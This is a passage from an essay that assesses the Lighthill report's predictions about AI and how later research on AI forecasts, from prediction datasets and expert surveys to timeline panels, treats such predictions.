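Lighthill's pessimism about theorem proving was narrower. He dismissed only the general proof procedures of mathematical logic, and he expected progress to come from closer observation of "how mathematicians actually prove theorems".

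General search did have some success by his deadline. In *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997), the American computer scientist William McCune reported that his program had taken about eight days to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since the 1930s. But the problem involved only a few short equations, which made it unusually suitable for a machine, and most of mathematics remained far beyond such programs.

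The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test. It dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

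A computer can check a proof without running into the combinatorial explosion, because it follows a single path. But a blind search for a proof does run into it, so no machine could have proved the Riemann hypothesis that way. Claude had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, which ideas were worth trying.

Lighthill was right that blind search would fail and that machines would need knowledge from people. Even his remark about observing mathematicians looks shrewd. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to build this knowledge into programs themselves, one narrow field at a time. The mistake was serious because it was much of the reason he thought general-purpose programs were hopeless.

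Some evidence against the assumption already existed in 1990. Michie described companies that had stopped relying on experts to explain their own rules, because skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do. A good typist, for example, struggles to fill in the letters on a diagram of a keyboard. The companies instead had programs infer the rules from records of experts' decisions, so the knowledge still came from people but nobody had to put it into words. One system built for Siemens contained more than 30,000 such rules.

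### The chess bet

Lighthill described the chess programs of 1972 accurately and did not predict whether or when they would improve, so chess is not another of his failed predictions.

Two of Lighthill's critics, McCarthy and Michie, bet on a forecast with a deadline. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a party in Edinburgh in August 1968 where David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that he was wrong, and Michie agreed to take half of McCarthy's side. In his review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy mentioned his £250 share and wrote that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose it.

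McCarthy and Michie lost the bet in 1978, when Levy beat the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Both paid promptly. Two of Lighthill's best-known critics had been too optimistic in a forecast about chess that had a deadline. Programs did not beat any of the top human players until the late 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

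Lighthill and McCarthy both underestimated how far search could take chess programs. Deep Blue won mainly by searching very fast on specialised chips, with a scoring formula that people had tuned. Lighthill had described the same division of labour between machine and people in 1972 but treated it as a reason for discouragement. McCarthy had thought that even master-level play would need more than better search, including an ability to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas.

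### Lighthill's claim of vindication

Lighthill thought events had proved him right. Agar cites a 1986 interview with him titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He had some grounds for this. Expert systems, which were narrow and relied on human knowledge, were then the field's commercial success, and nobody had built a general learning system. Four years later, Lam still judged that Lighthill had probably got more things right than wrong.

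But in 1986 there were still eleven years left in the period covered by the forecast that AI would split. Lighthill also said in the interview, as Michie quotes him, that he had seen his mission as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. He cannot fairly count the weakness of research he set out to discourage as a successful forecast, at least in the country he was advising. Later in 1986, Hinton and two colleagues published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method usually used to train neural networks with several layers.

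### A defence from the era of deep learning

*A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2018) updates a 2017 defence of Lighthill and extends his critique to deep learning. The title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists have a duty to try to refute their own theories. Meyer argues that AI programs are ordinary programs in which programmers express their own ideas, and that faster computers have not changed this. In his view, AI rests on the mistaken belief that all knowledge consists of formal sentences provable from axioms.

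Some AI researchers of Lighthill's time, including McCarthy, did hope to express knowledge in formal logic. But Meyer is wrong to describe deep learning as automatic logical deduction. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit its training examples. It needs no axioms, and programmers do not write out the knowledge by hand.

Grandmasters had begun to surprise chess programs with unusual openings, and Meyer made the testable prediction that "more and more of the best players" would be able to defeat computers. The opposite happened, and the leading programs are now so far ahead that grandmasters use them to prepare for games against each other but no longer play serious matches against them. In December 2017, before Meyer revised the paper, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, learned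 by playing against itself, and then beat one of the strongest existing programs. AlphaZero had learned for itself how to score a position, the part of a chess program's work that Lighthill had credited to people.

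## The report as evidence in research on AI forecasts

People who cite the Lighthill report as a warning or a blunder are arguing from a single case. Researchers who study AI timelines prefer to gather many past predictions, put them into a common format and look for consistent errors, hoping to correct today's forecasts. Lighthill hardly features in this work, largely because of how researchers built their collections.

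### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known collection of AI predictions dates from 2012. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median expert's prediction if a source reported the views of a group. He also labelled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

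The forecasts often differed by fifty years, even among experts. The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures. This fitted research on expertise, which finds that experts judge well when they get quick feedback. People who forecast human-level AI do not quickly learn whether they were right.

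The disagreement is strong evidence, because when forecasts are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence, because a prediction from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected AI within about forty years. Short predictions will therefore dominate any list of failures, whether or not the forecasters shared a bias. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, also thought the forecasts might be informative in aggregate even though individual ones were often wrong by decades.

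Later evidence on expertise comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that subject experts did about as well as "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. But superforecasters are not typical non-experts, and the tournament covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI.

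### Missing sceptics

AI Impacts later cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not about general AI, and by adding a few predictions, leaving 65 (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). The median prediction was that AI would arrive in thirty years, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%. The people who made public predictions in those years seem to have been unusually hopeful.

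Neither that page nor AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about a 1972 poll of computer scientists, cites Lighthill, and Armstrong and Sotala do not discuss him either. He gave no date for human-level AI for them to record. His closest forecast was that nobody would build a highly general learning system in the 20th century. That does not fit Armstrong's method, which needs a year in which the forecaster expects AI to arrive. AI Impacts also records the latest year by which a forecaster considers AI unlikely, so it could have listed 2000 for Lighthill, but only if his general learning system counts as human-level AI, which is debatable.

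Other sceptics have been left out in the same way. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The collection listed the bet as a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, who said yes, but had no entry for Mitchell Kapor, who said no. Even a careful collector can miss people. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may have no reason to.

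AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, and found that the public statements gave dates less than a decade earlier. People who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to work on it, and surveys do not remove this second bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that it could amount to decades. Neither bias applies to Lighthill, who worked in another field and wrote about AI only because the council asked him to.

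### Four types of prediction

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) defines a prediction more broadly, as any falsifiable statement about future AI, which would include Lighthill's. It sorts predictions into four types, all of which appear in his report.

| Type | What the forecaster claims | Example from the Lighthill report |
|---|---|---|
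| Timelines and outcomes | Something will or will not happen by a certain date | Nobody will build a highly general learning system before 2000 |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, a certain result will follow | If researchers apply Winograd's methods to a much wider world, the combinatorial explosion will defeat them |
| Plans | A certain approach will achieve a certain goal | Closer study of how mathematicians work will improve theorem-proving programs |
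| Issues and metastatements | There is an obstacle, or something is true of the whole field | People must supply a program's knowledge, one narrow domain at a time |

Some of Lighthill's claims fit the table only loosely. His remark about mathematicians, for example, was hardly a worked-out plan. But the table shows how much a timeline dataset leaves out. Lighthill based his case against general-purpose programs mainly on the obstacles in the bottom row, and he was most seriously wrong about them. A dataset that included only his forecast for 2000 would therefore make him look like a better forecaster than he was.

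Armstrong and colleagues warn that even eminent physicists and mathematicians are generally no better than anyone else at predicting AI. This seems to count against Lighthill, though their own case studies show that credentials are a weak guide to who predicts well. They write that the founders of the field who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference should, by any reasonable standard, have been far more reliable than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI from outside in 1965, but Dreyfus did much better. *AI prediction case study 2*, which deals with Dreyfus, adds that blindly believing outsiders would also have been a mistake, since they are usually wrong.

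### Muehlhauser's study

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know whether past hype about AI was a reason to expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic. For his 2016 study, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up the original sources of many predictions, and considered how he would have reacted to them at the time.

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, and he thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The collection contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser believes that many experts had learned from the field's earlier failures. Publication bias may also be part of the explanation, because someone who didn't expect human-level AI soon had little reason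 to publish a date.

Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the collection. Collectors with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

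The Lighthill report appears in Muehlhauser's study only as one of the events that mark the start of the first AI winter. He did not assess its arguments because he was looking for doubts that a reader could have found in the 1950s and 1960s. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, impressed him most. He had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but decided that Dreyfus had been "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He did not set out those reasons, so his verdict is only a considered impression. He stopped reading a 1961 book by another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, after four chapters. Taube had argued that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why it would not rule out human intelligence too.

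Some doubters were closer to the field. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth conference, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a discussion in 1961, he had suggested that recognising patterns might require a new kind of computer in which no single component had a simple job of its own, which is a fair description of a neural network. At the same discussion, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation.

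Muehlhauser guessed that he might have believed the hype if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have shared Shannon's and Pierce's doubts. He admitted that he could not tell, because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone.

### The 1972 survey

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is the survey of 67 computer scientists from 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Lighthill's report, then unpublished, is the article's first reference, but Michie cited it only for the date when AI began. The survey also asked when AI would benefit industry and when it would contribute to the study of the brain. These questions are close to the tests Lighthill set for category B.

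Respondents could answer that human-level systems would arrive in 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or in more than 50. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 63 people answered this question, of whom none chose 5 years and one chose 10. In the same period, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, described machines as "still remote" from human-level intelligence.

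The experts surveyed in 1972 were not uniformly optimistic. Their median answer was 50 years, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost all later surveys had given shorter times, typically thirty to forty years. She also noted that the MIRI collection held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, while this survey alone had 63 answers. Armstrong's method had reduced the survey to a single median, which gave dozens of cautious researchers the same weight as one enthusiast who had published a prediction.

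The survey has serious limits. Michie did not explain how the respondents were chosen, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he had run the poll himself. The poll offered so few options that someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have picked 50. A poll from 1972 also does not show what people thought in 1960, before many of the disappointments. And 27% is a sizeable minority, and the date they expected, 1992, passed without anything like human-level AI. Lighthill did have correspondents with such hopes for the 1980s and 2000, but they did not speak for the whole field.

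### From past hype to present error

Anyone who argues that AI forecasts are probably too optimistic now because they were in the past has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases to treat as similar to the present one. The choice largely determines the answer. Public predictions from before 1980 suggest strong over-optimism, but a later survey of experts does not. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared that survey's predicted milestones with events and found that the experts had predicted six too early and six too late.

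Even the most recent forecasts support opposite conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little, AI experts had also expected too little, and the heads of AI companies had expected only slightly too much. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. Its author concedes that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot, the same selection effect that distorts the older collections. Todd's comparison is more useful for judging expert opinion as a whole, because it includes groups whose members did not all volunteer a bold claim.

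Famous cases make a poor reference class because people remember them for their consequences. According to Michie, the council's own computing committee had drafted a favourable review, but hardly anyone cites it. A fair test would need all the reviews of young research fields, including dull and favourable ones, and what became of each field.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a report like Lighthill's has a 90% chance of appearing when a field has stalled and a 60% chance when the field is about to advance, since funders get impatient and early results disappoint in both situations. The report then multiplies the odds of a stall by 90/60, or 1.5, so someone who started with even odds would raise the probability of a stall only from 50% to 60%. If fields about to advance attracted such reports just 10% of the time, the same report would raise the probability to 90%.

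Further critics add less evidence than they seem to, because critics who have all studied the same disappointing programs and read each other's work are not independent. If they were independent, five reports of the weaker kind would bring the odds to about 7.6 to 1 (1.5<sup>5</sup>).

Methods have also changed, both in AI and in forecasting. The optimists of the 1960s were extrapolating from hand-written programs that solved small problems, and they had few measurements. Forecasters can now check their predictions within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours,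 compared with an actual 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. Better measurements provide some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, but they do not prevent wishful thinking, and a trend in software tasks may be a poor guide to other work.

### Current timelines

Recent expert panels do not appear to have been swayed by hype. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that carried million-dollar prizes. In November 2026, about a year after the paper appeared, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem in 2012 to illustrate how hard it is to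 predict an insight. One proof fourteen years before the deadline does not refute a 60% forecast, but it gives no reason to think the panel expected too much.

Forecasts still differ by decades, partly because they refer to different achievements. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AI reaches this milestone this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.
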